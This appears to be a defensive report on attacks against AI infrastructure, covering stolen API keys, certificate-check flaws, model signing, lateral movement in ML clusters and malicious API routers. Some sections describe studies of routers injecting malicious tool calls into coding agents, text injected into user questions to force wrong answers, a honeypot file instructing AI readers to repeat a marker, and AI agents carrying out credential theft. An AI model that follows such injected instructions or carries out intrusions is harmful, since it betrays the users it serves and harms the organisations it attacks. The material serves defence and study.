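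Victims of key theft can lose access to their accounts as well as money. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that a hacking tool sold on criminal forums runs on stolen keys. The provider sees the criminals' activity under the victim's account. If it bans the account, the criminals can switch to another stolen key, while the victim has to explain what happened.

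### Thousands of credentials in under six hours

In September 2026, Google described a campaign in which AI agents carried out most of the credential theft. The attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems. Then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents. The agents scanned other organisations for weaknesses, collected credentials, and fixed problems along the way with little human help. The traffic came from the first victim's network addresses, so it looked legitimate to its targets.

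The campaign took thousands of credentials in under six hours. Mitchell reports that the attacker used the AI system to plan, build and run the operation. According to CyberInsider, Google considered the agents' speed and independence significant but saw no new hacking technique. Defences that worked against older, slower versions of this attack should therefore still work, unless they rely on a person responding the next day.

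Google found an attackers' server that could organise and check more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. Automated checking makes stolen keys much more valuable to a thief by showing which ones still work and what they open.

Public accounts of these attacks on AI services describe many stolen keys but no credential stuffing in the strict sense. In the September campaign, the agents harvested credentials by scanning for weaknesses, not by trying passwords from one site on another. None of the routes that Google listed for LLMjacking requires a reused password, and the Stony Brook thieves found keys that the researchers had deliberately exposed. The evidence that credential stuffing works comes from universities, shops and companies such as Uber.

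AI companies are still vulnerable to credential stuffing because they use the same kinds of login as other companies, and their employees are presumably about as likely as anyone else to reuse a password. A successful attack can also look like an ordinary login, so some victims may never learn how the intruder got in. But there is stronger evidence for protecting keys first.

### Defences, and where each one falls short

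**Checks against breached passwords.** A company can refuse passwords that have appeared in a leak without revealing them to the service that checks. In one widely used method, a program hashes the password and sends the service only the first few characters of the hash. The service returns every leaked hash that starts with those characters, and the program checks whether the full hash is among them.

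If a company checks for leaked passwords only when someone chooses one, it misses later leaks. Nisenoff and colleagues found that many people had created their vulnerable passwords before the breach that exposed them. Companies can catch these passwords by repeating the check when people log in. A check for exact matches will still miss small variations on leaked passwords, which accounted for 45 percent of the researchers' correct guesses.

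Requiring longer passwords may help as well. The number of vulnerable accounts at the university fell steeply after it raised the minimum for new passwords from 8 characters to 12 in 2015. Only 1,417 of the 12,247 correct guesses based on reuse would have met the new rules, probably in part because the passwords people used elsewhere were too short. The researchers note that a decline in large public breaches may also have contributed to the drop. Accounts that accept only passkeys avoid the problem of password reuse, because each passkey works only on the site it was made for.

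Many services use rate limits, which lock an account or slow down logins after several failures. These work well against password guessing but much less well against credential stuffing, because attackers try each account only once and can disguise their requests as ordinary traffic (Verizon, *Additional 2025 DBIR research on credential stuffing*).

A service can look for automated logins across all its accounts instead. Cloudflare's *Password reuse is rampant* found that 95 percent of login attempts with leaked passwords came from bots. But blocking every login that uses a leaked password would lock out many customers. CyberInsider reports that nearly 41 percent of successful logins at websites behind Cloudflare between September and November 2024 used leaked passwords, and many of these were presumably by the accounts' owners. Asking for a second proof of identity is better than refusing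 the login.

The most useful limit for API keys is a hard cap on spending. It can reduce a possible $1 million bill to a small one, while an alert only helps if someone reads it in time. But the thief must not be able to raise the cap. In one intrusion that Mitchell describes, an attacker with an exposed code-hosting token switched on AI services in the victim's cloud and then requested a higher GPU quota. A limit on one key also does little if its holder can create more keys.

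Secret scanning programs search code for text that looks like a key. They are most useful before the code is published, when they can stop a developer from uploading the file. Once a key is public, the company has to find it before bots do. A scanner that runs once an hour would leave a new key exposed for 30 minutes on average, six times as long as Microsoft's attacker needed.

A scanner that searches only the code repository won't find a key in a container image or on a scientist's laptop. It can also easily miss an ordinary password, which has no standard format. When it does find a key, somebody still has to cancel it and look for signs that a thief has used it.

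A program can request a temporary token each time it starts work instead of storing a permanent key. The cloud platform verifies the identity of the machine or service account and issues a token that expires after, say, an hour. A copy left in a notebook or an old version of the code soon stops working.

Temporary keys would especially hurt resellers of stolen keys. Whoever held the Stony Brook researchers' OpenAI keys could wait weeks before using them, which would be impossible with a key that lasted an hour. Temporary keys are much less effective against a fast intruder, who could take five minutes to steal a one-hour key and still have 55 minutes to use it. They also don't help much if the attacker controls the machine that requests them, since the attacker can keep asking for new ones. And if a temporary key has permission to create accounts or permanent keys, an intruder can use it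 to get access that lasts long after the key expires.

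## What can an attacker read or change between two machines?

An attacker who can read network traffic can steal a key without finding it in a notebook, because programs send their keys with each request. An attacker who can also change the traffic can swap a file while a program is downloading it. At the chatbot company, the nightly cleaning job, the training cluster and the deployment program all exchange data with other machines many times a day.

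In these attacks, the program asks for the right address and someone on the path interferes, whereas a relayed login depends on someone visiting the wrong address. The attacker might run a hotel's Wi-Fi network, control a piece of network equipment, or tamper with the system that translates names into network addresses. An intruder in one of the company's machines may also be able to interfere with traffic to and from the machines around it.

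### How a client checks a certificate

TLS protects against this kind of interference by encrypting the connection and detecting any change made in transit. The encryption gives little protection unless the client also checks the server's identity, because the client could otherwise open an encrypted connection to the attacker, who can read everything sent over it.

The client relies on a certificate, a file that records which name a public key belongs to. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. Operating systems and browsers come with a list of authorities to trust.

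When a program connects to a server, the two sides first exchange numbers from which only they can calculate a fresh encryption key. The server then sends its certificate. The program follows the signatures from the certificate, usually through an intermediate authority, to an authority on its list of trusted ones. It also checks that the name in the certificate matches the name it asked for and that the certificate has not expired.

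Anyone can copy a certificate, so the server must also sign a record of the exchange so far, which only the holder of the matching private key can do. The signature covers the numbers the two sides exchanged, so an attacker can't replace them unnoticed.

If the program skips these checks, an attacker can answer in the server's place with a homemade certificate. The program then encrypts its key and its request and sends both to the attacker, who can open a second connection to the real server and pass the messages along. Everything seems to work, because only the skipped checks would have produced a warning.

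Programmers often switch the checks off for an innocent reason. Many companies run their own certificate authority for internal servers, and it isn't on the standard list of trusted authorities. A program that connects to one of these servers rejects the certificate and reports an error, which goes away when someone disables the check. The safe solution is to add the company's authority to the program's list.

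### Two programs that downloaded models without checking

The SageMaker Python SDK is a library for controlling SageMaker, Amazon's service for training and running models. Older versions of the library turned off certificate checks when someone imported a model for Triton, a program that runs models and answers requests (GCVE, 2026). *CVE-2026-1778* (CVE Reports, 2026) traces the flaw to one line of code, a quick fix to suppress errors during downloads. The line changed the default for the whole process, so it could also remove protection from unrelated connections.

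An attacker on the network path could have replaced the model, or software it needed, and run their own code inside the container serving the model. Amazon fixed the flaw in versions 2.256.0 and 3.1.1. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1886* (2026), customers with private certificates should add their own certificate authority to the container image instead of relying on the old behaviour.

X-AnyLabeling is a free program that uses AI models to help people label images. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-79785 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, its downloader checked neither the chain of signatures on the server's certificate nor the server's name. The program checked downloaded files only for a valid model format. VulnCheck's *X-AnyLabeling before 4.0.0-beta.9 Improper Certificate Validation in Model Downloads* credits Yu Sun with finding the flaw.

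The damage from a swapped file would depend on its format. With an ONNX file, the attacker would choose the model that labels the user's images. A company that trained on those labels could have poisoned training data even if nobody had broken into its data store. Some PyTorch files can contain program code as well as weights, and older releases of PyTorch ran that code when loading the file, which would let the attacker run programs on the user's computer.

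There is no known real attack using either flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the SageMaker flaw on 3 February 2026, but that was a day after the flaw was published. GCVE also lists a forecast from late August of about a 0.24 percent chance of exploitation within 30 days. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-79785* (2026) lists no evidence of attacks on X-AnyLabeling as of 23 November and gives a similar forecast of 0.2 percent.

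The lack of reports is only moderate evidence that nobody has used these flaws, because the victim's program shows no error and the real server has no record of a request that never reached it. But an attacker first has to get onto the path between a particular computer and the server. That is much harder than scanning the internet for open registries, so most thieves probably have easier options.

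CodeAnt AI's *Disabled TLS Cert Validation (CWE-295) in Emlog Pro AI* describes a similar mistake in a blogging program, which skipped certificate checks when it contacted model providers. Someone able to intercept the traffic could steal the API key and alter the model's answers.

### Checksums, signatures and who holds the key

A program can also check the downloaded file itself. One common method uses a checksum, a short value calculated from the file's contents. The publisher posts the file's checksum, and the user's program calculates the checksum of the file it received and compares the two. If the checksum function is well chosen, finding a second file with the same checksum is practically impossible.

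Comparing a file's checksum with the expected value catches damaged downloads, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the connection if the checksum arrives over the same connection. The attacker can send a malicious file *g* with its checksum *H(g)*, and the values will match. The checksum has to reach the user by another route. For example, the programmers of X-AnyLabeling could have written the expected checksums into the program before releasing it, but they would then have had to update the program whenever a model changed.

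A digital signature, which passkeys also use, avoids that problem. The publisher gives users a public key once, in advance. For each new model, the publisher signs *H(f)* with the matching private key, and the user's program checks the signature. An attacker can still send *g* and *H(g)*, but can't produce a valid signature for *H(g)* without the private key.

| Check | Does it catch a file swapped on the network? | Does it catch a file swapped on the server? |
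|---|---|---|
| The server's certificate | Yes | No |
| A checksum sent over the same unverified connection | No | Only if the attacker leaves the checksum alone |
| A checksum obtained earlier by another route | Yes | Yes |
| A signature made with a separately held key | Yes | Yes |

Large models often consist of many files. A model-signing program calculates a checksum for each file and signs the list of checksums, so changing, adding or removing a file makes verification fail. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The tool can use Sigstore, a service that gives the signer a short-lived certificate after a login and records the signature in a public log. The publisher then has no permanent private key for an attacker to steal. An attacker who takes over the publisher's login may still be able to sign a malicious model,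 but the publisher has a chance to notice the signature in the log.

An HMAC is a kind of checksum that depends on a secret key, and it protects files only if the key is kept from anyone who can change them. AWS's *CVE-2026-8596 & CVE-2026-8597* (2026) describes how the SageMaker library used an HMAC to protect model files but left the key within reach of people who could change them. Unlike a digital signature, an HMAC is made and checked with the same key, so any program that can check a file can also create a valid HMAC for a malicious one.

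The library stored this key among the container's environment variables, and SageMaker showed it in plain text to any account with permission to view the model's settings. An intruder with that permission and write access to the model files could replace a model and create a valid HMAC for the replacement. The second flaw was that the part of the library that handled Triton models loaded them without checking their integrity. Versions 2.199 to 2.255 had both this flaw and the certificate flaw.

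Amazon fixed both problems in May 2026, but models built with the old versions could keep the exposed key until customers rebuilt them. In September, AWS's *CVE-2026-83551* (2026) disclosed another exposed HMAC key in the same library, in the part that runs pipeline steps. To use either key, an attacker needed an account with access to the customer's cloud, which they could get through phishing or a leaked API key.

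Signing has other limits. A signature shows who approved a file and that nobody has changed it since, but a company can unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data. An attacker may also be able to substitute an older model that has a genuine signature, unless the program loading it checks the version. The program also has to refuse unsigned files, or an attacker can remove the signature.

### Mutual authentication inside a cluster

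In an ordinary TLS connection, only the server presents a certificate. The client usually identifies itself afterwards by sending a password or key. With mutual authentication, the client presents a certificate too and signs a record of the exchange with its private key. It never sends the private key, so the server can't copy it and use it elsewhere.

This is useful inside a cluster, where most connections are between programs. At the chatbot company, the model registry could accept new models only from the training pipeline's service account, and requests for models only from the deployment program, which would check the registry's certificate in return. An intruder on the notebook server might reach the registry over the network, but wouldn't have a certificate it accepts. Companies can automate this with a service mesh, software that issues certificates to each service and renews them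 often.

Mutual authentication doesn't help if the intruder takes over the deployment machine, because the intruder can then use that machine's certificate. The company still needs to limit what each account can do.

PyTorch's security policy warns that, for performance reasons, its tools for spreading work across many machines send messages unencrypted and don't check who is connecting. The developers intend these tools for private networks. A company that uses them has to keep other machines off the training network, because an intruder who gets onto it may be able to read the traffic or run code on the training machines.

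### Routers between an agent and a model provider

Many companies deliberately put an intermediary on the path between two machines. An API router, for example, receives requests for AI models and forwards them to one of several providers. It lets developers switch between models, share a budget and keep the providers' keys in one place. The container image for LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router, has been downloaded more than 240 million times.

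The client's TLS connection ends at the router, which opens a separate one to the provider. Both connections can have valid certificates and strong encryption, but the router has to decrypt each message before sending it on, so it can read the prompts, code and credentials in the traffic and change the replies.

This matters most for agents, which are AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. A coding agent sends the model a description of its task, and the model returns a tool call, which is an instruction to edit a file or run a command. The agent's software carries out the instruction on the developer's computer, so a router that changes the tool call can make the agent carry out an instruction the model did not generate.

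In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how agents respond to this. They tested four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) on realistic programming tasks with 400 hand-designed malicious changes. The model providers behaved honestly, and only the router interfered.

The router altered replies at four levels of subtlety. At the first, it replaced the model's reply with a malicious tool call. At the second, it added the malicious call to the genuine reply. At the third, it also rewrote the explanation to match the new action. At the fourth, it used a model to generate a new reply that blended the malicious action with what the provider's model would naturally have written.

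Without extra protection, all four agents had a defence success rate of 0 percent at every level. The agent's software cannot distinguish the provider's reply from the router's version, and most users let it act without approving each action. The model could not have prevented this either, because the router changed its answer after the model had finished.

Fu and colleagues also tried two defences on Claude Code, a list of permitted actions and a second language model that reviewed each reply. Both helped in some settings, but neither fully prevented the attack. A list that permits software installation, for example, may also permit a malicious package with a plausible name.

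The experiment measured what a dishonest router could do but did not measure how common such routers are. Fu and colleagues cite a survey by Liu and colleagues that tested 428 routers and found 9 (about 2 percent) that inserted malicious tool calls and 18 (about 4 percent) that misused credentials passing through them. The true figures could be higher, because 2 of the routers used methods to evade detection and others may have done so successfully. People who buy cheap access from resellers of stolen keys presumably face a greater risk, because the seller is already a criminal.

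### Using hardware to keep the router's owner out

Connecting directly to the provider removes the risk from the router. For companies that need a router, *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design called AEGIS. It uses an enclave, a region of a processor that the rest of the computer can't read or change, even if the computer's owner is dishonest.

The client's TLS connection ends inside the enclave. Before sending a prompt, the client asks for an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that includes a hash of the program running inside. The client checks that the hash matches that of the program it expects and that the attestation belongs to this connection. If either check fails, the client does not send the prompt.

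The program in the enclave forwards each message unchanged, and only to providers on a fixed list. The rest of the router handles accounts and billing but never receives the text of a message.

Xie and colleagues tested AEGIS against four attacks by a malicious router: altering a tool call, replacing a software package with a similarly named fake, interfering only under certain conditions to avoid detection, and searching the traffic for credentials. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed against AEGIS. AEGIS added about six milliseconds per request on the router itself, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to reply.

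An attestation proves which program is running but not that it is harmless, so somebody has to read the code. Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part to 851 lines to make this practical. In a small trial, they planted ten security faults in the code and asked two coding agents to find them. One found eight and the other all ten.

The design assumes that the model provider is honest and that the enclave hardware works as intended. It does not cover physical attacks on the processor or attacks that infer its secrets from side effects such as timing. The router's operator also has to choose to use the design. Malicious operators won't, but a company can refuse to use any router that fails the check.

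Fu and colleagues suggest that providers should guarantee the integrity of their replies. A provider could sign each reply, and the agent could check the signature before acting. The agent could then detect an altered tool call even if the router has no special hardware. Unlike AEGIS, signing wouldn't stop the router from reading prompts or stealing credentials.

### Changing the question instead of the answer

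An intermediary can cause harm without seeing the reply. *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can add text to a user's question on its way to a model. A malicious browser extension could do this. The user sees only the original question and the model's answer.

The experiment used three kinds of alteration on three sets of factual questions, 3,000 in total. One added an instruction to give a wrong answer. Another put a false statement about the subject before the question, and the last put an unrelated fact there. An attack counted as successful if it caused a wrong answer to a question the model would otherwise have got right.

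The plain instruction worked best, with a success rate of up to 85.3 percent. The model could probably have answered correctly in these cases, but it followed the added instruction because it received it as part of the user's question. A newer model might handle false statements better, but it would still have trouble telling a user's instruction from one that someone else had added.

The models tended to be less certain when the instruction made them answer wrongly. Fastowski and colleagues used this to train detectors, which reached an average AUC of up to about 95 percent for a specific attack. An AUC of 95 percent means that, given one altered and one untouched question, the detector gives the altered one a higher suspicion score 95 percent of the time. Detecting attacks without knowing which kind to expect was much harder. That weaker result is more relevant in practice because defenders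 don't know an attacker's method in advance.

Certificate checks don't prevent this attack when the extension changes the question before the browser encrypts it. A company can reduce the risk by limiting which extensions its staff can install.

### What encrypted traffic still reveals

TLS hides what a message contains but not when it was sent or roughly how long it is. Most chatbots send their replies in small pieces as the model produces them, so the sizes of the encrypted packets follow the lengths of the pieces. The time between packets depends partly on how long the model took to generate each piece.

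Whisper Leak, a study Microsoft published in November 2025, collected encrypted replies from 28 language models and trained classifiers to recognise conversations about a chosen topic, such as money laundering, from packet sizes and timing alone. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could record the same sizes and timing.

For many of the models, the researchers estimated that an eavesdropper could find 5 to 20 percent of the conversations on the topic without any false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it. Among a million conversations, the eavesdropper would identify 5 to 20 of the roughly 100 on the topic. The attack would miss most people who asked about money laundering, but it could be very dangerous for those it found. The eavesdropper has to choose the topic and train on it beforehand, and can't read the conversation.

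Providers can make the pattern less informative by adding random padding to each piece, sending several pieces together, or inserting dummy packets. The researchers found that each method weakened the attack but none stopped it completely. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to their streamed replies. AEGIS doesn't solve this problem either. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the router's owner can still see the length and timing of messages and how many tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) each request used.

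### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

All the attacks so far leave the encryption itself intact. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that tests of unreleased AI models had led each company, independently of the other, to weaknesses in encryption methods that help to secure internet traffic. The problem lies in the mathematics of these methods, so fixing a bug in a program won't remove it.

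The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. They did not publish their methods or name the affected algorithms. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that it isn't publicly known whether the findings break any algorithm or only weaken the assumptions behind it.

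Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports some independent confirmation from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, but would not say whether exploiting it requires a quantum computer. The discovery is separate from the papers Anthropic published a few days earlier on the lattice mathematics behind some post-quantum standards.

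If the weaknesses affect the exchange that creates TLS's encryption key, an attacker could record traffic today and decrypt it later. The US National Security Agency has warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). A recorded API key would be useless if its owner had replaced it before the attacker decrypted it, but model weights and customers' emails could stay valuable for much longer.

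If the weaknesses affect signatures, an attacker might forge a certificate and impersonate a server. This would work only on new connections and would not expose recorded traffic. Signed models could be a longer-lasting problem, because a program may check a signature years after the publisher made it. Publishers would have to sign their old models again with a method that doesn't have these weaknesses.

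Companies have made more progress on protecting key agreement against quantum computers than on protecting certificates. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026), 73 percent of human connections to Cloudflare's network already use a post-quantum method to agree on keys, but they still rely on older certificates to prove identity. The figure may be a poor guide to machine learning infrastructure, where most traffic is between programs.

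The announcement has mainly changed the timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 and aims to be ready to issue the new certificates by the end of March.

A company that runs AI systems should find out where it uses older cryptographic methods and first upgrade the connections that carry data that must stay secret for years. Post-quantum cryptography won't protect a program that skips certificate checks, and it won't stop a router from reading everything that passes through it or an attacker from using a stolen API key.

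## What does an intruder do after getting in?

An intruder who logs in to a notebook with a data scientist's stolen password usually doesn't yet know which other machines are on the company's network, what the account can do on them or where the company keeps its models. Finding this out is called network exploration.

The intruder typically starts by checking what the stolen account can do, then looks through the files and settings on the machine. A program needs the address of the database it uses, and usually a password or key as well, so an intruder who reads its settings may learn both where the database is and how to log in to it.

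Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) records one intruder's attack on marimo, a free notebook program. In April 2026, a security advisory disclosed a flaw that let anyone who could connect to a marimo server run commands on it without logging in. Sysdig set up decoy servers that had the flaw and contained fake credentials. The first attack came less than ten hours after the advisory.

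The intruder spent nine seconds confirming that the flaw worked, left, and came back two minutes later to look around by hand. On a third visit, the intruder took less than three minutes to copy fake cloud keys from a settings file, try to read everything else in the folder and look for keys to other machines. More than an hour later, the intruder returned to reread the settings file and check the command history, probably to see whether another attacker had been there. The intruder installed nothing, so the owner of a real server would have had few traces to find.

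Attackers also spend much of their effort gathering information before they get in. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy AI servers, run by the company Vectoral, that received 426,832 requests in four weeks. Roughly three quarters of the requests were attempts to find out what a server had, such as which models. Only about 6 percent of the visiting addresses sent a request for a model to generate anything.

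### Why machine learning systems are easy to cross

Data scientists often can't say in advance which data or machines an experiment will need, so administrators tend to give them broad access. Sysdig notes that research teams frequently set up notebook servers outside the normal security review, and that these servers may run with broad cloud credentials. On a shared notebook server, an intruder with one person's login may also find keys that colleagues have pasted into their code.

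A training scheduler exists to run programs that people send it, so anyone with permission to submit a job can run code on the cluster without exploiting any flaw. An outsider could only do the same on an ordinary web server if it had a serious flaw.

Those jobs often share a service account, so a quick experiment may run with the same permissions as the job that publishes the company's main model, and the logs may not show who took a particular action. If the account can read and change everything in storage, so can any code that runs under it.

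IBM's X-Force Red team has used these weaknesses in tests for clients. In one scenario that Hawkins describes, the testers started from a phished employee and got into a data scientist's workstation. Credentials on the workstation opened a notebook containing a plain-text password for the server that tracked experiments and held the model registry. In another, the testers searched a shared drive and found a token for the code repository. They used it to change code that a training machine then ran, which gave them access to the machine.

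Hawkins also found that an attacker could do serious damage with limited permissions. To replace a model on SageMaker, an attacker needed permission to change files in storage, but only read access to SageMaker itself. An administrator who checked only the SageMaker permissions could wrongly conclude that the account was harmless.

Such attacks could be hard to notice. In earlier research published in January 2025, Hawkins and Thompson found a lack of public rules for detecting misuse of machine learning platforms.

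### What a stolen notebook login can reach

The chatbot company could work out its exposure by drawing its system as a graph. Each point (node) in the graph represents a part of the system, and an arrow from one node to another means that an intruder in the first may be able to get into the second. Suppose the graph has six nodes and six arrows.

| Arrow | What lets an intruder cross it |
|---|---|
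| Notebook → code repository | The notebook contains a token for reading and editing code |
| Notebook → storage | The data scientist's account can read the training data |
| Code repository → scheduler | Training jobs fetch the latest code and run it, so anyone who can edit the code can run programs on the cluster |
| Scheduler → storage | All jobs run under one service account, which can read and change every file |
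| Scheduler → registry | The same service account can publish models |
| Registry → inference server | The server loads whichever model the registry marks as current |

The arrows leading out of the notebook show what an intruder can reach with a stolen notebook login. They lead first to the code repository and storage, and from there to the scheduler, then the registry, and finally the inference server. The intruder can therefore reach all six nodes, even though the data scientist has no account on the inference server.

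An intruder who reaches the inference server here can choose which model it runs. They might also be able to run programs on the server if the company uses a model format that can contain code.

If the company makes the token in the notebook read-only, the intruder can still read the code but can't change what the training jobs run. This removes the arrow from the repository to the scheduler. The login now gives access only to the notebook, the repository and storage, so the intruder can still steal the training data but can't replace the model that customers use.

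Other permission changes can achieve much less. If the company leaves the token unchanged and removes the notebook's access to storage, the intruder still reaches all six nodes, because the scheduler provides another route to storage.

Stopping the service account from publishing models seems more useful, because it removes the arrow from the scheduler to the registry and the intruder can then reach only four nodes. But if the service account can change the storage where the registry keeps its model files, the intruder can replace a model there, as in Hawkins's SageMaker finding. That adds an arrow from storage to the registry, and the intruder can again reach all six nodes.

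Many data scientists can submit jobs directly from their notebooks. That access would add another arrow from the notebook to the scheduler, so the intruder could still get through even if the token were read-only.

A data scientist also has to change code to do the job. A real company might let the scientist propose changes but require a colleague to approve them before the cluster runs them. This blocks the same route unless the intruder also controls the colleague's account. Companies can also remove arrows by segmentation, which limits which parts of the network can connect to each other.

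A computer can do this calculation for thousands of accounts and machines, but the result is accurate only if the list of arrows is complete. A forgotten key in an old notebook may be missing from the list. Intruders look for such keys, so they can probably reach more nodes than the company's graph shows.

### Ray clusters that accept jobs from anyone

The ShadowRay attackers exploited Ray, a free program for spreading work across machines. By default, Ray runs jobs without checking who sent them. According to GitLab's database of security advisories, Ray's developers recommend turning on token authentication and plan to make it the default in a future release.

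Attackers had already compromised thousands of servers when the security company Oligo reported the original ShadowRay campaign in March 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a new campaign by different attackers, who mainly wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Oligo discovered this campaign in November 2025, but it may have started in September 2024.

Once the intruders could submit jobs to a cluster, they easily spread through it by getting a list of its machines from Ray and submitting a job to each one. They didn't need another password or a flaw in the other machines, because Ray's scheduler already had permission to run programs on all of them. They also used the clusters they had taken over to find and attack other Ray servers on the internet.

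One of these clusters had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The attackers also took credentials that gave them full control of a live application's database. Another server was connected to shared storage with 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the attackers could have stolen models from some machines, but do not show that this happened.

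Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand when it did its original research. It confirmed only some of them as vulnerable or compromised, and others were decoys.

Ray's developers dispute that the missing login is a flaw. They say Ray is supposed to run the code it receives, and they tell users to keep it inside a strictly controlled network. Lumelsky and Elbaz object that many users don't follow this advice, and that companies may overlook a problem when there is no patch to install. The developers are right that Ray has to run submitted code to be useful, but legitimate users could still run their jobs if Ray required a login, so the plan to make it the default seems sensible.

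Putting Ray on a private network keeps out strangers, but it may not keep out someone who has stolen a notebook login. If the notebook server can connect to a Ray cluster that doesn't require a login, the intruder can submit jobs to it. In the graph, every machine that can connect to the cluster has an arrow to its scheduler.

### From a notebook to an internal database

On 10 May 2026, an intruder used the marimo flaw to get into a notebook server that was open to the internet. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes how the intruder got from there to an internal database:

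1. The notebook server held two cloud credentials, which the intruder copied.
2. These credentials opened the cloud account's store of secrets, where the intruder found a private key for logging in to another machine.
3. That machine was a bastion host, a gateway that staff use to reach a company's internal systems. It had a file containing the database password.
4. The intruder used the password to copy the contents of the database.

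The timeline from Clark, who works for Sysdig, runs for about 69 minutes from the first connection to the last database query, although he says the whole attack took less than an hour. The intruder began collecting credentials within the first minute, but about an hour passed before anyone used them in the cloud account. The database was fully copied about six minutes later.

The owner therefore had about an hour to cancel the stolen credentials if somebody noticed the theft from the notebook, but only a few minutes if nobody noticed until the credentials were used.

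Clark does not name a victim. Sysdig had run decoy notebooks with the same flaw in April, so this system may have been a decoy too. If so, the case would still show how an intruder behaves, but not how well a real company had protected its systems.

Clark argues that an AI agent chose the steps after the initial break-in. He says the intruder guessed which tables the database contained, as a language model might. This evidence is fairly weak, because the intruder had asked for a list of tables eight seconds before copying the first one. A comment in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", is better evidence, because it appeared among commands that arrived too quickly for a person to type. An AI system could have left that comment in a script written beforehand, but Clark also notes that the intruder repeatedly used the results of one step to choose the next.

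A person can also move quickly with enough preparation. In September, Sysdig described an attacker who went from a marimo notebook to a bastion host in eight seconds. The Hacker News' *Human Attacker Exploits Marimo RCE, Reaches SSH Bastion in Eight Seconds* (2026) reports that the attacker issued more than 850 commands during a nine-hour session. Mascellino's *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (2026) reports that the attacker spent about four hours building and testing the tools. The eight seconds cover only the time the finished tools took to run and exclude the time the attacker needed to explore the network.

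Sysdig had left a trap for AI agents on this server, a file instructing any model that read it to repeat a hidden marker. In the attacks Sysdig had studied that used this flaw, every AI-driven attacker had repeated the marker. This attacker looked at the file twice and never repeated the marker, which is good evidence that a person was in control.

The May and September attackers followed almost the same route, from a notebook through a store of secrets to a bastion host. Mascellino reports that Sysdig advises limiting a notebook's cloud credentials so that they can't read the key to the bastion. Removing that permission would have blocked both attacks at the same point, whether a person or an AI agent was choosing the steps. Either intruder could still have used the notebook's credentials for anything else they allowed.

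Some intruders find credentials that give them control of much more than one machine. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes a November 2025 attack on an AWS environment in which the attacker gained administrator privileges in eight minutes. These privileges usually include the power to change other accounts' permissions. *AI-Driven Attack Gains AWS Admin Privileges in Under 10 Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the attack began with stolen credentials and compromised 19 separate cloud identities. The attacker also used the victim's AI models and specialised chips.

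Clusters have powerful service accounts too. Many companies manage containers with Kubernetes, a program that starts them on different machines and can give each one a service account token. In June 2026, Sysdig reported another attack through the marimo flaw, in which an automated intruder broke out of a container and used a stolen token to copy every secret in the cluster's store. If those secrets include credentials for the registry and the data stores, a single token can expose most of a machine learning system.

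Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, found that attacker operations involving Kubernetes, including token theft, rose 282 percent in a year. The figure comes from the company's own monitoring, so part of the rise could reflect wider use of Kubernetes or changes in what the company monitors.

### How often do attackers use AI to explore and move?

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is Anthropic's study of how attackers use its models at different stages of an intrusion. It examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's actions to techniques in ATT&CK.

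Most of these attackers used AI to prepare. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67 percent) used it to develop malware, while only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement. These figures don't measure how common lateral movement is in real attacks, because an attacker might write malware with Claude and then explore the victim's network by hand or with another company's model.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) interprets its data as a sign that attackers are increasingly using AI after they get in. Between the first and second halves of the year it covers, use of AI for account discovery, which means finding out which accounts exist in a system, rose 8.9 percent, while use for phishing fell 8.6 percent.

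That is plausible, but the changes are small and could have other causes. Guru and colleagues included only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to classify. The figures could change even if attackers overall worked the same way, for example if Anthropic got better at recognising account discovery or if people who wanted phishing emails moved to other models.

The 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk attacker. But Anthropic's own score gives lateral movement a high weight and partly measures how much the model contributed to harm. The result is therefore better evidence of which accounts worry Anthropic most than of which attackers succeed most often.

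A list of techniques also may not show how much of the work an AI system did on its own. An espionage group that Anthropic reported on in November 2025 used 30 techniques, and dozens of accounts with medium risk scores each used about as many. The group received the maximum score of 100 because it had built a system in which Claude carried out many stages of the attack and decided what to do next, with people stepping in only at a few key moments.

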